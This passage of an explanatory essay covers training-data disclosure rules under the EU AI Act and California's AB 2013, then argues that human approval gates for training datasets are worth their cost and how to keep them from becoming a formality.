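These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

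The amendment also makes it easier to check for bias. Developers of any AI system or model may process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity or health, when they strictly need it to detect and correct serious bias, subject to strict conditions on access and deletion. The law states that this permission does not oblige developers of systems that are not high-risk to look for bias.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have been subject to separate rules since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their developers must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can ask to see, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. The summary must follow the Commission's template. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence need not provide the documentation, but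 Article 53, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains no such exemption for the summary.

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, is also a disclosure law. It covers anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use by Californians (Goodwin, 2025). Developers have to publish a "high-level" summary of their training data that covers, among other things, its sources, its amount, the period it covers and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information (ConductAtlas, *California AB 2013 AI Training Data Transparency*). But the law does not define "high-level" (Crowell & Moring, *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, 2025), and it sets no specific penalty.

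OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published some form of disclosure by the deadline, according to Mondaq. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic describe their data only in broad terms, without detailing individual datasets. This may become the norm, since Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to base their disclosures on these.

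Elon Musk's xAI sued instead, arguing among other things that the law is too vague and endangers trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block enforcement, according to *California's Data Transparency Law*, a page by AI CERTs, which sells certifications. Commentators cited in *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* counter that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without revealing sensitive details. This argument holds only if the two companies' broad summaries satisfy the law, which is hard to know while "high-level" is undefined.

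| Rule | Who it covers | In effect from | Must a person look at training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not expressly; developers must examine it for bias |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | No; people oversee the system in use |
| AI Act, Annex IV | High-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | No; documentation only |
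| AI Act, Article 53 | General-purpose models | August 2025 | No; documentation and a public summary |
| AB 2013 | Generative AI for public use in California | January 2026 | No; public summary only |

China's recommended sampling standard has people read some of the data. The European and Californian summaries help outsiders ask better questions about sources, but a broad summary could not have revealed that a filter had removed half of the good Scots pages. None of these laws requires an approval step, so a developer that wants one has to set it up and give somebody the power to reject a dataset.

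### Whether gates are worth their cost

Developers have reason to hesitate about approval gates, which can slow work down. People who approve things all day may also stop looking at them, as the overloaded code reviewers seem to have done. A signature given without checking can be worse than none, because everyone else assumes somebody has checked.

The answer to both complaints is to have few gates and place them well. If the gate applies only to data that enters a real training run, engineers and curation agents can try as many recipes as they like, and an agent that writes 50 recipes in one search sends only one request for approval. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If ten changes to data or rewards lay behind each update, and each change took five hours to review, as the threshold decision did, reviewing them all would take one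 person about six weeks a year, which is little work for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

This counts only working hours. A request may also wait for days, which does little harm if the previous dataset is good enough to keep using, but can delay a launch that depends on the new one. Managers will then press the approver to sign, and no design removes that pressure entirely. Requiring a written decision by a named manager to overrule her helps.

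A low refusal rate is weak evidence that an approval gate has become a formality, because engineers who expect a careful review may fix problems before they ask. A team can learn more by occasionally submitting a deliberately bad request, such as a threshold change that removes most of one language, with the real counts and samples attached. If the data lead approves it, the team cancels the change before training and finds out whether she had too many requests, too little time or no real freedom to refuse.
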